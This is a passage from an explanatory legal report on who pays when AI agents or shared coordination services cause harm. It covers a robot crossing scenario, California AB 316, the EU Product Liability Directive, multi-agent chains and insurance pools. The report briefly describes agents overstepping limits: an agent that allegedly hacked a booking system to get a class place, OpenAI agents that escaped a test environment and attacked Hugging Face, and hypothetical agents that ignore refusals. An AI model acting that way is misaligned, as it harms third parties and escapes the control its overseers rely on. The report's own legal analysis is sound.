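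Some shops also paid for delays they could not control. Two Florida retailers sued the networks in 2016, alleging that they had bought chip terminals and trained their staff but could not use the terminals until the payment companies certified them. In the meantime, they bore the losses as if they had not prepared. A slot service that both set the technical standard and certified operators could put a delivery firm in the same position, so a liability shift is fair only if the companies that would become liable have a real chance to comply.

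The new EU regulation similarly makes the merchant's payment company liable to the customer's bank for losses that result when the company applies an exemption from strong customer authentication. A merchant may prefer a quicker checkout with fewer checks, but its side then pays for the fraud that gets through.

### When an agent does the buying

Companies that build payment systems for AI agents have concentrated on proving what the user approved. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact contents of the shopping cart, and a user who wants the agent to buy something later signs a mandate stating what it may buy and within what limits. The signed records accompany the payment, so whoever decides a dispute can compare the purchase with what the user approved.

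Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has an approved agent sign its requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell it from a hostile bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to one agent. At launch, all three systems mainly helped companies identify agents and confirm what users had approved. They relied on existing card rules and consumer law to divide losses, and none came with a liability shift comparable to the one for chip cards.

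Existing rules work reasonably well when a thief takes over the agent, but badly when the agent misunderstands its instructions. Suppose a user authorises an agent to spend up to €400 on a flight to Porto, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for €380 in the wrong month. The credentials are genuine, nobody stole anything, the price is within the limit, and the seller supplied what the agent ordered.

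A bank could probably argue correctly that the user authorised the payment. American rules on debit payments generally treat a transfer as authorised if the consumer gave the person who made it access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. It isn't settled how that rule applies to software. Under the EU text, the user would have a much stronger case if the agent had spent €900, because the mandate would show that no one consented to that amount. So the refund may depend on how precisely the user wrote the mandate. A user who signed "flight to Porto, May, under €400" has better protection than one who signed "flight to Porto, under €400", though both wanted the same thing.

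Refund-first rules have limited use for agents because they suit payments that nobody approved. If an agent makes a foolish payment within its authority, the user has to seek compensation from the company that built or ran the agent.

### The cost when recourse fails

If one company pays first, the customer in the earlier example gets €2,000 back on Tuesday without hiring a lawyer or understanding the software. The companies then argue among themselves, and they have the records, staff and time to do it. A company that expects to pay first also has a reason to keep good records, because it will need them to get its money back.

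The objection is that careful companies can end up subsidising careless ones. Suppose a slot service with 200 operators as customers must pay victims first. A $1 million accident happens once every five years on average, and in half of those accidents the operator at fault has no money. The service loses an average of $100,000 a year that it cannot recover, or $500 per operator. If it charges everyone the same, a firm with excellent sensors pays $500 a year for accidents caused by firms with bad ones, and those firms have little reason to improve.

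PSD2's insurance condition is one answer, since it makes the careless company's insurer pay. Charging risky operators more would also help, although small new firms have no record to judge their risk by. The service could exclude the worst operators, but a law that compels access limits that power for good reasons, and somebody would have to check that the service wasn't just using it to get rid of competitors' customers.

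Britain uses a cruder method for scams that trick people into sending money. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has normally had to refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. Neither bank has to prove that the other was careless. This can be unfair, because a bank with excellent controls pays the same half as a bank with terrible ones. But the better bank should face fewer of these cases, and both save the cost of thousands of arguments about fault. The split works partly because most losses are small enough for two large banks to absorb. It would be harder to defend if one case could cost $1 million and bankrupt a company that had done nothing wrong.

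### If the firm whose robot hit the pedestrian paid first

The pedestrian at the crossing has no bank to pay first, so a legislature would have to choose the first payer. The slot service has a contract with both firms and a log of every grant, but one $1 million claim could bankrupt it. The firm whose robot struck the pedestrian is easier to find, because its name is probably on the robot. In this example, that firm is Firm A, and the law makes it pay first and then recover from the others.

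Full compensation for an injury can't be paid the next day, as a refund for a stolen payment can, because the amount isn't yet known. A broken hip may take a year to heal, and valuing the harm may take longer. The law could still require Firm A to pay medical bills and lost wages as they arise, and the rest once a court or a settlement fixes the amount.

In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, Firm A pays the pedestrian $1 million and demands reimbursement. The service has to prove that its system worked, but its log shows that it did not. Firm A then recovers the others' shares and bears only its own. If the service has no money, the pedestrian still receives full payment, as under joint and several liability. The legislature would also need to stop the service from capping Firm A's claim by contract, as drone traffic providers can do with their customers' claims.

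In case 2, Firm B's agent sends its robot in without a slot. Only Firm A can produce a valid grant, so Firm B should repay most or all of the money. If Firm B is insolvent, Firm A pays for the recklessness of a competitor it had no power to exclude. The subsidy objection is most convincing here, and a city that made the slot service accept all operators should at least require each one to show that it could pay such a claim.

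Case 3 causes the most trouble because the standard has no rule on when a slot expires, and everyone followed the standard. The service can show that its software expired the slot after a minute, as designed, and Firm B can show that it held a valid slot. If that is all they have to prove, as it would be for a payment app with clean records, neither owes anything. Firm A must then pay the whole $1 million, unless it can show that the standards body or the service's designers were careless. If Firm B's robot had touched the pedestrian instead, Firm B would have been the one left to pay.

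An automatic split would be fairer here. If Firm A, Firm B and the service each had to bear a third of any loss that nobody could attribute to one of them, each would owe about $333,000, and all three would have a reason to press the standards body for a rule on when a slot ends.

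## AI agent laws and proposals: the operator or developer answers

Making Firm A pay first was mostly a matter of convenience, because its name is on the robot. Most lawmakers who have written rules for AI agents go further and say the company behind an agent should answer for what the agent does. They have given much less thought to the services the agent relies on.

### Why look to the agent's side first

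Firm A decided to send the robot, chose the errand and the agent's tools, keeps the delivery fee, and can call the robot back. The slot service has only an agent's request to use the crossing at 10:02, and the pedestrian doesn't know about the request.

The decision to send a robot matters because some risk remains even when everyone is careful. Suppose well-built robots injure one person per 200,000 crossings, at an average cost of $1 million, or $5 a crossing. If crossing saves Firm A only $3 compared with a slower, safer route, the injuries cost more than the crossing saves. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for these injuries and will keep crossing. Under strict liability, it would take the slower route. The slot service can't make this choice for Firm A, because it doesn't know what the trip is worth or what other routes exist.

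The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, argues that a company has a reason to test and monitor its systems if it expects to pay for harm, and that immunity leaves injured people with losses they did nothing to cause. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, added that those who benefit from AI should also accept its risks.

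The agent's side often includes two parties, the developer and the operator. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The user was the operator because he set the task, but he had asked for nothing improper. The developer had built an agent that treated a full class as an obstacle to get around, so the developer seems the better party to pursue. If the user had given the agent a stolen password, he would be the obvious person to blame. The owner of the booking system, a small reservation service, could share the blame if the system was extremely easy to break into.

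### California removes one excuse

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under its main rule, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (section 1714.46(b), reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*).

The committee knew of no company that had won a case with that argument. It gave Air Canada as an example of a company that had tried. In 2022, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

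Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). The bill is simple, but its power is more doubtful, because the injured person still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported the bill but told legislators that it would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

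The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about an automated system, including evidence that someone else was at fault. Legislators amended the bill on 2 September 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). The final law lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

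The California rule does not mention shared infrastructure, but that last phrase lets a defendant raise its role. Firm A may not argue that its agent decided to enter the crossing by itself, but it may argue that the slot service gave the agent permission. If the court applies several liability, the pedestrian has to collect $10,000 from the service instead of Firm A for each percentage point of fault that Firm A shifts to the service.

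AB 316 applies to the slot service only if the service meets the definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which covers systems that "infer" from their input how to generate outputs. A program that grants slots first come, first served probably doesn't infer anything. A service that uses a trained model to choose which robot goes next probably meets the definition, and its operator could not blame the model for the harm.

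AB 316 is harder to apply when agents delegate work to other agents. Srinivasan imagines an agent built by Company X that hands part of a job to Company Y's agent, which then calls Company Z's. She objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence. Most likely, each loses it for its own agent. It is less clear whether Company X also "used" Company Z's agent, which X never chose and may never have heard of. Unless it did, X can argue that Z's agent acted alone and present this as evidence about causation. Either way, AB 316 does not divide the loss among the three.

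### Singapore leaves the operator accountable

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting the risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

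According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but operators remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, whether they built the agents or use someone else's. A delivery firm in Singapore therefore could not excuse itself by saying that it bought its route planner from a developer.

None of the four parts sets a rule for dividing a loss between an operator and a service that many operators share. A pedestrian would have to rely on Singapore's ordinary law of negligence, though a lawyer might use the guidance to show what a careful operator would have done.

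### The EU makes manufacturers pay without proof of carelessness

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), comes closest to a rule for shared infrastructure. It covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Earlier products fall under the 1985 rules it replaces.

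Article 4(1) counts software as a product. According to the recitals, this includes software that customers use over the internet without installing it. A developer that sells a route-planning agent is therefore a manufacturer.

An operator that only buys and uses the agent is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it depends on national law. But an operator can become a manufacturer if it builds the agent for its own use (Article 4(10)(c)), puts its own brand on the product to present itself as the maker (Article 4(10)(b)), or substantially modifies the product and then puts it into service (Article 8(2)). A delivery firm that retrains its robots to drive faster in the rain could well count as a manufacturer under Article 8(2).

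Under Article 5, only human beings and those who take over their rights, such as an insurer that has paid a hospital bill, can claim. Article 6 limits the damage to death and injury, harm to property that the victim does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data. The pedestrian can therefore claim, but Firm A can't use the Directive to recover the cost of its wrecked robot, and a company whose purchasing agent paid the wrong supplier can't use it to recover the money. The Directive therefore doesn't cover much of what could go wrong between companies' agents. The pedestrian has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and whom to claim against.

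#### When a coordination service is part of the robot

The Directive does not apply to services as such, but Article 4(4) defines a component to include a related service. Article 4(3) defines a related service as a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, which is fairly similar to a service that allocates a crossing.

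The slot service probably meets this definition if Firm A's robot will not enter the crossing without a grant. The argument is weaker if the robot can cross safely on its own sensors when the service is down. Oddly, this means a better backup makes the service less likely to count as a component of the robot.

The robot's manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the connection was within its control. Under Article 4(5), that means the manufacturer made the connection itself, or authorised or consented to it. The recitals add that making a connection technically possible is not consent, and neither is recommending a brand or failing to forbid one. Much therefore depends on how the robot came to use the slot service:

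| How the robot came to use the service | Is the service a component within the robot maker's control? |
|---|---|
| The robot maker runs the slot service | Yes |
| Another company runs it, and the maker sells it as part of the robot | Yes |
| The robot supports an open protocol, and Firm A picks the service | Probably not |
| The city makes every robot use one service | Unclear: the maker may have built the connection but had no choice of service |
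| The service is the robot's mobile internet connection | No, the recitals exclude internet access |

The third row is the ordinary situation for agents that coordinate through a protocol such as A2A. An open protocol is meant to let agents connect without the developer approving each connection in advance, but under the Directive, control depends on whether the manufacturer approved the connection. The robot maker is therefore less likely to be liable for the infrastructure's mistakes when the infrastructure is more open.

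If the service is a component within the maker's control, Article 8 makes the maker liable for harm from the service's defects, even if the robot itself works perfectly. The maker can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. If it sells a robot in January and the slot service installs a faulty update in March, the maker is liable if the update causes a collision in April.

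The service provider also appears to be liable. Article 4(15) lists providers of related services among the businesses the Directive covers, although Article 8 refers to the "manufacturer" of a component, a term that fits a service provider awkwardly. The provider would have a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the cause was the robot's design or instructions from its maker.

If the service is not a component of the robot, the pedestrian can still argue that the slot software is a defective product in its own right. Its maker would reply that it provides a service, which the Directive doesn't cover. That reply would be reasonable if the company's staff assigned the slots by hand, but it is much less convincing when a program does all the work, because the Directive covers software however it is supplied. No court has had a chance to decide when such a service counts as a product.

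Two parts of the infrastructure, the internet connection and the written standard, seem to fall outside product liability altogether. However, a robot that loses its signal halfway across and keeps going could itself be defective. The recitals state that information is not a product, so a document setting out how agents should request slots probably isn't one either.

#### Several products, one injury

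Article 7(2)(d) requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects on a product of other products that can be expected to be used with it, including through a connection. The recitals mention smart homes. A thermostat maker, for example, has to consider the window controller that will run alongside the thermostat, and a robot maker would likewise have to consider slot services. It is debatable whether Firm B's robot also counts as a product used with Firm A's. Firm A does not use it, but both robots use the crossing together, and people are hurt when they meet there.

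Article 12 imposes joint and several liability when two or more businesses are liable under the Directive for the same damage. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the damage. Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting what the injured person can recover.

Under Article 14, whoever has paid has a right of recourse against the others, according to national law. However, a company that builds a small firm's software (broadly, one with fewer than 50 staff) into its product can agree with that firm never to seek its money back. The aim is to protect small software companies, which could not survive a $1 million claim. The pedestrian loses nothing, because the product's maker owes the full amount anyway.

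The Directive also eases the injured person's burden of proof in complex cases, which could matter as much as any of these rules.

### The White House prefers lawsuits

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI agents, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law is adequate. For example, the main federal hacking law requires intent. If an agent breaks into a booking system on its own initiative, its developer did not intend the break-in, and the agent's own intentions don't count because it is not a person. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that current law might hold nobody responsible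 if an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

Hacking is the worst case for this policy. A pedestrian with a broken hip can bring an ordinary negligence claim without proving intent, but has to persuade a court what a careful company would have done, and few settled practices exist. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that current law leaves most plaintiffs in this position. Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to make its developers strictly liable, but that negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

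So safety rules complement lawsuits. Someone harmed by a drone operator can point to a regulation listing what a careful traffic service does, while a plaintiff suing over an AI agent has to build such a list from expert testimony. That is expensive, and the next plaintiff may have to do it again.

Two proposals in Congress would change the standard. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it did not reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack. This is close to a negligence standard, but limited to harm from hacking. It would help the person who lost a place in the fitness class if the developer had set no sensible limits, but it would help the pedestrian only if an agent had hacked its way into a slot. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers strictly liable, meaning they would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable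 care.

As Stanciuc describes them, both proposals make the developer liable, and neither includes a rule for the services that agents share. Under a law like Trahan's, the pedestrian might be able to recover from the developer of Firm A's agent by proving only that the agent caused the injury, but have to prove carelessness to recover from the slot service. The pedestrian would then have good reason to sue the developer, even if a double grant by the service was the main cause. The developer would need a right of recourse against the service, and a strict liability law that didn't provide one could leave the service with little reason to fix its software.

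### California v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, testing how far existing law reaches. The suit concerns a July incident in which the company's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had built the agents and set their task, so it was both developer and operator.

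The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories against OpenAI. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The alleged nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

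The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. AB 316 is based on the same idea, although the state is not suing under it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His argument is a fair point about which companies should change, but it is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

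The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint refers to more than 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations quite differently, but the court orders and the surrender of profits are likely to matter more.

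The state has not asked for damages, so its case would not compensate an injured victim such as a pedestrian. It has only filed its allegations, and the court has not yet ruled on whether either legal theory fits. Four advocacy groups have separately sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition statute. They ask only for court orders (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

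Hugging Face is shared infrastructure, since many AI developers depend on it, but in this dispute it was the victim, which makes the agent's side easy to blame. Nuisance law could also apply to shared infrastructure that causes harm, such as a slot service that kept sending robots into each other on a public street. That would endanger the public at least as directly as a badly run experiment does.

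### When one agent hires another

Srinivasan's three options cover harm that arises between agents from different companies. Legislators could make the developers jointly and severally liable, divide the loss according to fault, or presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent, which assigns the subtasks, bears primary responsibility. That developer could overturn the presumption with evidence.

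Suppose a building manager uses an agent from Company X to look after a lift. When the lift stops, X's agent asks Company Y's agent to diagnose the fault and Company Z's agent to restart the lift. Y's agent reports it has "cleared" the fault, meaning it has reset the alarm. Z's agent takes this to mean the lift is safe and restarts it. A passenger is hurt, and the loss is $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, the passenger can collect $300,000 from any developer that the court has found liable and that has the money. Under proportional fault, the court must assign each company a percentage of the fault. If it assigns a third to each and Company Z is bankrupt, the passenger receives $200,000. Under the presumption, the passenger can sue Company X without working out what "cleared" meant, and X must pay unless it shows that the fault lay elsewhere.

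Srinivasan thinks existing doctrines fit this case badly. Courts have rules for a manufacturer that assembles a product from other companies' parts, but those rules assume the manufacturer chose the parts. Here, Company X's agent, not the company itself, chose Y and Z while the lift was out of order. Employers are liable for what their workers do on the job, but that rule depends on someone having authorised the work, and no human authorised this combination of agents.

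The presumption is attractive because it gives the passenger one defendant and gives Company X a reason to control which agents its own agent may hire. But Company X may have sold a general-purpose agent to thousands of customers, while the building manager decided to let it restart lifts. A legislature that adopted Srinivasan's presumption, which falls on the developer, should let the developer shift responsibility to an operator who used the agent for something plainly unsuitable.

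The presumption doesn't help at the crossing, because neither firm's agent hired the other. Both requested permission from the slot service. One could call the service the orchestrator, since it decides which robot goes, but it didn't set either robot's task and doesn't profit from the deliveries.

All three options divide the loss among agent developers. Srinivasan discusses protocols such as MCP and A2A as a source of evidence, but her proposal assigns no share of the loss to the company that runs a registry or the body that wrote the rules. If a registry had sent X's agent to an impostor posing as Company Z, the passenger would have to rely on ordinary negligence law for a claim against the registry.

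Dividing a loss by fault also requires a way to trace who contributed what. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity traceable to its developer. Such a record would help considerably in the lift case, because it would contain the word "cleared" and show who relied on it. A court would still have to judge whether Y's agent should have been clearer or Z's agent more careful, and reasonable courts could divide the same $300,000 quite differently.

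### An operator cannot police a service it does not run

Delivery firms have a strong objection to all of this. In case 1, Firm A requested a slot, received one and stayed within it. It can't inspect or correct the slot service's code, and if the city has named one service for the crossing, it can't switch to another. Threatening Firm A with a $1 million judgment will not make another company test its software. At worst, the careful firms leave the market and the slot service keeps running with the same bug.

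Those who would make the agent's side pay first can reply that Firm A can recover the service's share of the loss, so the service still pays for its mistake. Firm A also has the contract, the records and the engineers that the pedestrian lacks. It can reduce the risk beforehand by fitting better sensors or making its robots stop and look even when they hold a slot.

This reply is convincing only if the recourse works. The Directive protects the injured person from contract terms that limit liability, but a slot service can still cap what it owes its own customers unless national law prevents it. The exception for small software firms could also block recourse. If a robot maker builds in slot software from a company with 12 employees and agrees not to seek recourse, the maker bears the full cost of a double grant. It agreed to this voluntarily, but it will want to charge more for its robots.

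Some proposals add compulsory insurance because an operator with a right of recourse against a company with no assets recovers nothing. Without insurance, holding the agent's side liable makes every operator cover harm caused by the infrastructure, without receiving a premium for doing so. That might be tolerable for a delivery company with 10,000 robots, which could demand an audit of the slot service or help to pay for a better one, but it is much harder on a firm with five robots.

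### The crossing under these laws

In case 1, where the service grants the same slot twice, AB 316 makes almost no difference. Neither firm needs to blame its own agent, because each can produce a valid grant, which the law expressly lets it use as evidence that the service was at fault. The pedestrian must prove that each defendant was negligent. In the EU, the pedestrian could claim from the maker of the slot software if a court accepts that the software is a product. The robots' makers would be liable if the robots were defective, and a robot that drives into an occupied crossing because it has a reservation may well be defective. A maker that had sold the slot service as part of its robot would also be liable for the double grant.

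AB 316 is most useful in case 2, where Firm B's agent sent its robot in without a slot. The law bars Firm B from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own. The pedestrian still has to show that Firm B was careless, for example by failing to react when the agent ignored earlier refusals. Under the Directive, an agent that ignores a refusal is very likely defective, so its developer is strictly liable. Firm B is liable under the Directive only if it built, branded or substantially modified the agent or the robot. If Firm A's robot was also defective, perhaps because it could not detect an obstacle, its maker can't reduce what it owes the pedestrian by blaming Firm B.

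In case 3, nobody has specified when a slot ends. A California pedestrian may be unable to prove that anyone was careless, and AB 316 doesn't help, since no defendant is blaming its AI. The EU pedestrian is in a better position, because a court could find the robot defective if its maker could have foreseen that some slot services would end a slot after a fixed time but didn't design for it. A court could likewise find the slot software defective for releasing a crossing without checking that it was clear. The pedestrian could then collect the full $1 million from either maker without proving carelessness.

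The maker that pays could use Article 14 to recover part of the money from any other business liable under the Directive. The standards body that left the gap is probably not liable under it, because a written standard is information. To recover from that body, the maker would have to rely on national negligence law and persuade a court that standards writers owe a duty to those who follow their standards.

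## The case for insurance pools and capped liability

A right to recover money from the standards body is worth little if the body has little money. A $600,000 judgment against a slot service with only $250,000 would leave the pedestrian without full compensation and probably close the service for every firm that uses the crossing. Supporters of insurance pools want to avoid both results by paying injured people from a fund that the industry finances, and settling fault afterwards or not at all.

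### How American law insures nuclear accidents

The fullest working model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 for nuclear power. According to the *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021), the law was meant to ensure there was money for the public after a catastrophic accident and to stop the threat of enormous claims from keeping private companies out of the industry.

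An injured person can claim from the company licensed to run the reactor, even if a pump maker or the reactor's designer made the mistake. After a severe release of radioactive material, the company must give up most of its legal defences. The claimant then has to prove that the release caused the injury and how large the loss was, but not that anyone was careless.

In the United States, compensation for nuclear accidents comes from two layers of funding. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million each, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. With 95 reactors contributing, the second layer can raise about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% on those payments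 brings the total across both layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

Suppose a reactor accident causes $3.5 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million. Reactor operators split the other $3 billion, paying about $32 million for each reactor, including reactors a thousand miles away. Their payments are capped at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take two years.

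The industry owes nothing beyond $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from.

The operator's policy also covers anyone else who may be legally liable for the accident, such as the plant's designers or equipment suppliers. Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), which contains the NRC chairman's edits to a report for Congress, explains why. Suppliers had told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on their liability. Insurers can also put only so much money behind one accident. If every supplier bought its own policy, one accident could trigger dozens of them, so insurers would offer less to each customer, including the operator. A single policy for everyone leaves more money for the victims. The maintainers of the slot service's scheduling code are in a similar position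 to these suppliers, since they may earn little or nothing from the crossing but could face a $1 million claim.

The system had its largest test in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The insurance pool quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the last lawsuit did not end until 2003, and of the roughly $71 million the insurers paid, $29 million went to expenses rather than compensation.

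A levy also needs enough members to pay it. In 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress added the levy in 1975, but it didn't replace the government's promise for large reactors until 1982, when the 80th such reactor got its licence. If a pool for AI agents had only a dozen members, it would probably need public money behind it too.

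### Who would pay into a fund for agents

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes that every agent carry liability insurance, with premiums based on its reputation, safety certificates and past performance. The insurer would pay the victim and then seek the money from the agent's sponsor (the person or company that created or operates it), its auditors, or a deposit the agent had posted. Xu also describes a system based on these deposits, in which each agent would stake cryptocurrency as security for the harm it might do, and an agent with a poor reputation would have to stake more. Xu recommends starting with liability for sponsors and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes.

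Stakes suit small losses much better than large ones. If each of Firm B's 200 agents stakes $5,000, the firm has $1 million tied up, but the pedestrian can collect only $5,000 from the agent that caused the collision. Insurance can pay the whole claim because premiums from agents that cause no harm help cover it. Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its stake. Software can easily confirm that an agent missed a payment, but working out why two robots collided is much harder, and Xu lists verifying agents' physical actions among the field's unsolved problems.

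*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers a fund that would compensate people harmed by AI agents regardless of who was at fault. Precedents include no-fault car insurance, which twelve American states use, and the federal vaccine injury program, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s. The paper also discusses capping the damages that a developer could owe if it passes an independent audit. Another option would give such a developer immunity from claims by its own customers but not from claims by bystanders, who have no agreement with it.

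| | Who pays in | Whom the fund can pursue afterwards | Is a service provider's own mistake covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Reactor owners | Usually nobody, since the policy covers suppliers too | Yes |
| Xu, insurance | Agents or their sponsors | Sponsors, auditors, the agent's stake | Not provided for |
| Xu, stakes | Each agent | Nobody, since the stake is the fund | Not provided for |
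| Haykel, no-fault fund | Mainly developers | Those responsible, in one version | Unclear, since the fund is for harm by agents |

The last column shows a serious gap. If the slot service grants the same slot twice, a fund for harm by agents might pay because a robot hit the pedestrian, or refuse because the agents followed the service's instructions. A legislature that wants to protect shared infrastructure should copy Price-Anderson and cover everyone whose work contributes to the crossing. The service provider should also pay a premium, since its software can cause the accident. EU drone rules already require traffic service providers to arrange cover for their liabilities, though not through a shared fund.

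### What insurers exclude, and what they sell

Ordinary American liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson pool covers them. Insurers have started to exclude generative AI too, but nobody has set up a pool to replace the lost coverage.

The generative AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to ISO, the standards organisation. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes them as extra tools for underwriters, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. Verisk said the forms let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to the Big "I", the trade association for independent insurance agents (*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

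The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which means harms such as defamation. A firm with that form in its policy would still have cover for the pedestrian's broken hip. The broader form, CG 40 47, also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick.

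Verisk's definition covers a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. A route planner built on a language model almost certainly meets it, but a program that grants slots first come, first served does not, because it was not trained on data. So under the broader form, Firm A's insurer could refuse to pay for a collision that the slot service caused, on the ground that Firm A's agent sent the robot. Firm A would reply that the injury arose out of the double grant, and the pedestrian might have to wait while they argued.

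It isn't yet clear how many companies have lost cover. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, quoted in Insurance News, expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers will use the forms. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reported in April that the first notices of policies that expressly cover AI had started to appear. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines audits of AI agents with insurance for them. Fenwick compares these developments with cyber risk, which insurers first covered unintentionally, then excluded, and then covered under separate policies. If AI follows the same path, cover will return, but a small delivery firm could spend several years without it.

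### Premiums, caps and missing data

Insurance can make people careless. Suppose better sensors would cost Firm B $3,000 a year and prevent injuries that cost $10,000 a year on average. If Firm B paid for those injuries itself, it would buy the sensors. In a pool where 200 firms share every loss equally, the sensors would reduce Firm B's contribution by only $50 a year, so it would be better off without them. Haykel adds that if membership is voluntary, the safest companies may leave rather than subsidise the others, and contributions will rise for those that stay. Compulsory membership prevents companies from leaving, but it doesn't give Firm B a reason to buy the sensors.

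The usual reply is to base premiums partly on each member's safety record. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, sets premiums mainly by a reactor's size and location, but adjusts them for operating history. Serious accidents are too rare to show which operators are safer, so the insurers look at lesser problems, such as releases of radioactive material, and at how well the plant follows the rules. The slot service's log would contain similar evidence about delivery firms, including how often their agents ignore refusals and their robots overstay a slot. A pool could charge Firm B more after forty ignored refusals, without waiting for it to hurt someone.

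Levies after an accident give companies a reason to care about each other's safety, since each may have to pay for someone else's disaster. That reason is strong for nuclear operators, who could owe up to $158 million per reactor, although each reactor owes the same regardless of its safety record. A delivery firm that might owe $2,500 is unlikely to inspect a rival's robots, and small firms may disappear before they pay. Stakes would help secure payment, because a $5,000 deposit would cover the $2,500 levy even though it is too small to compensate the pedestrian.

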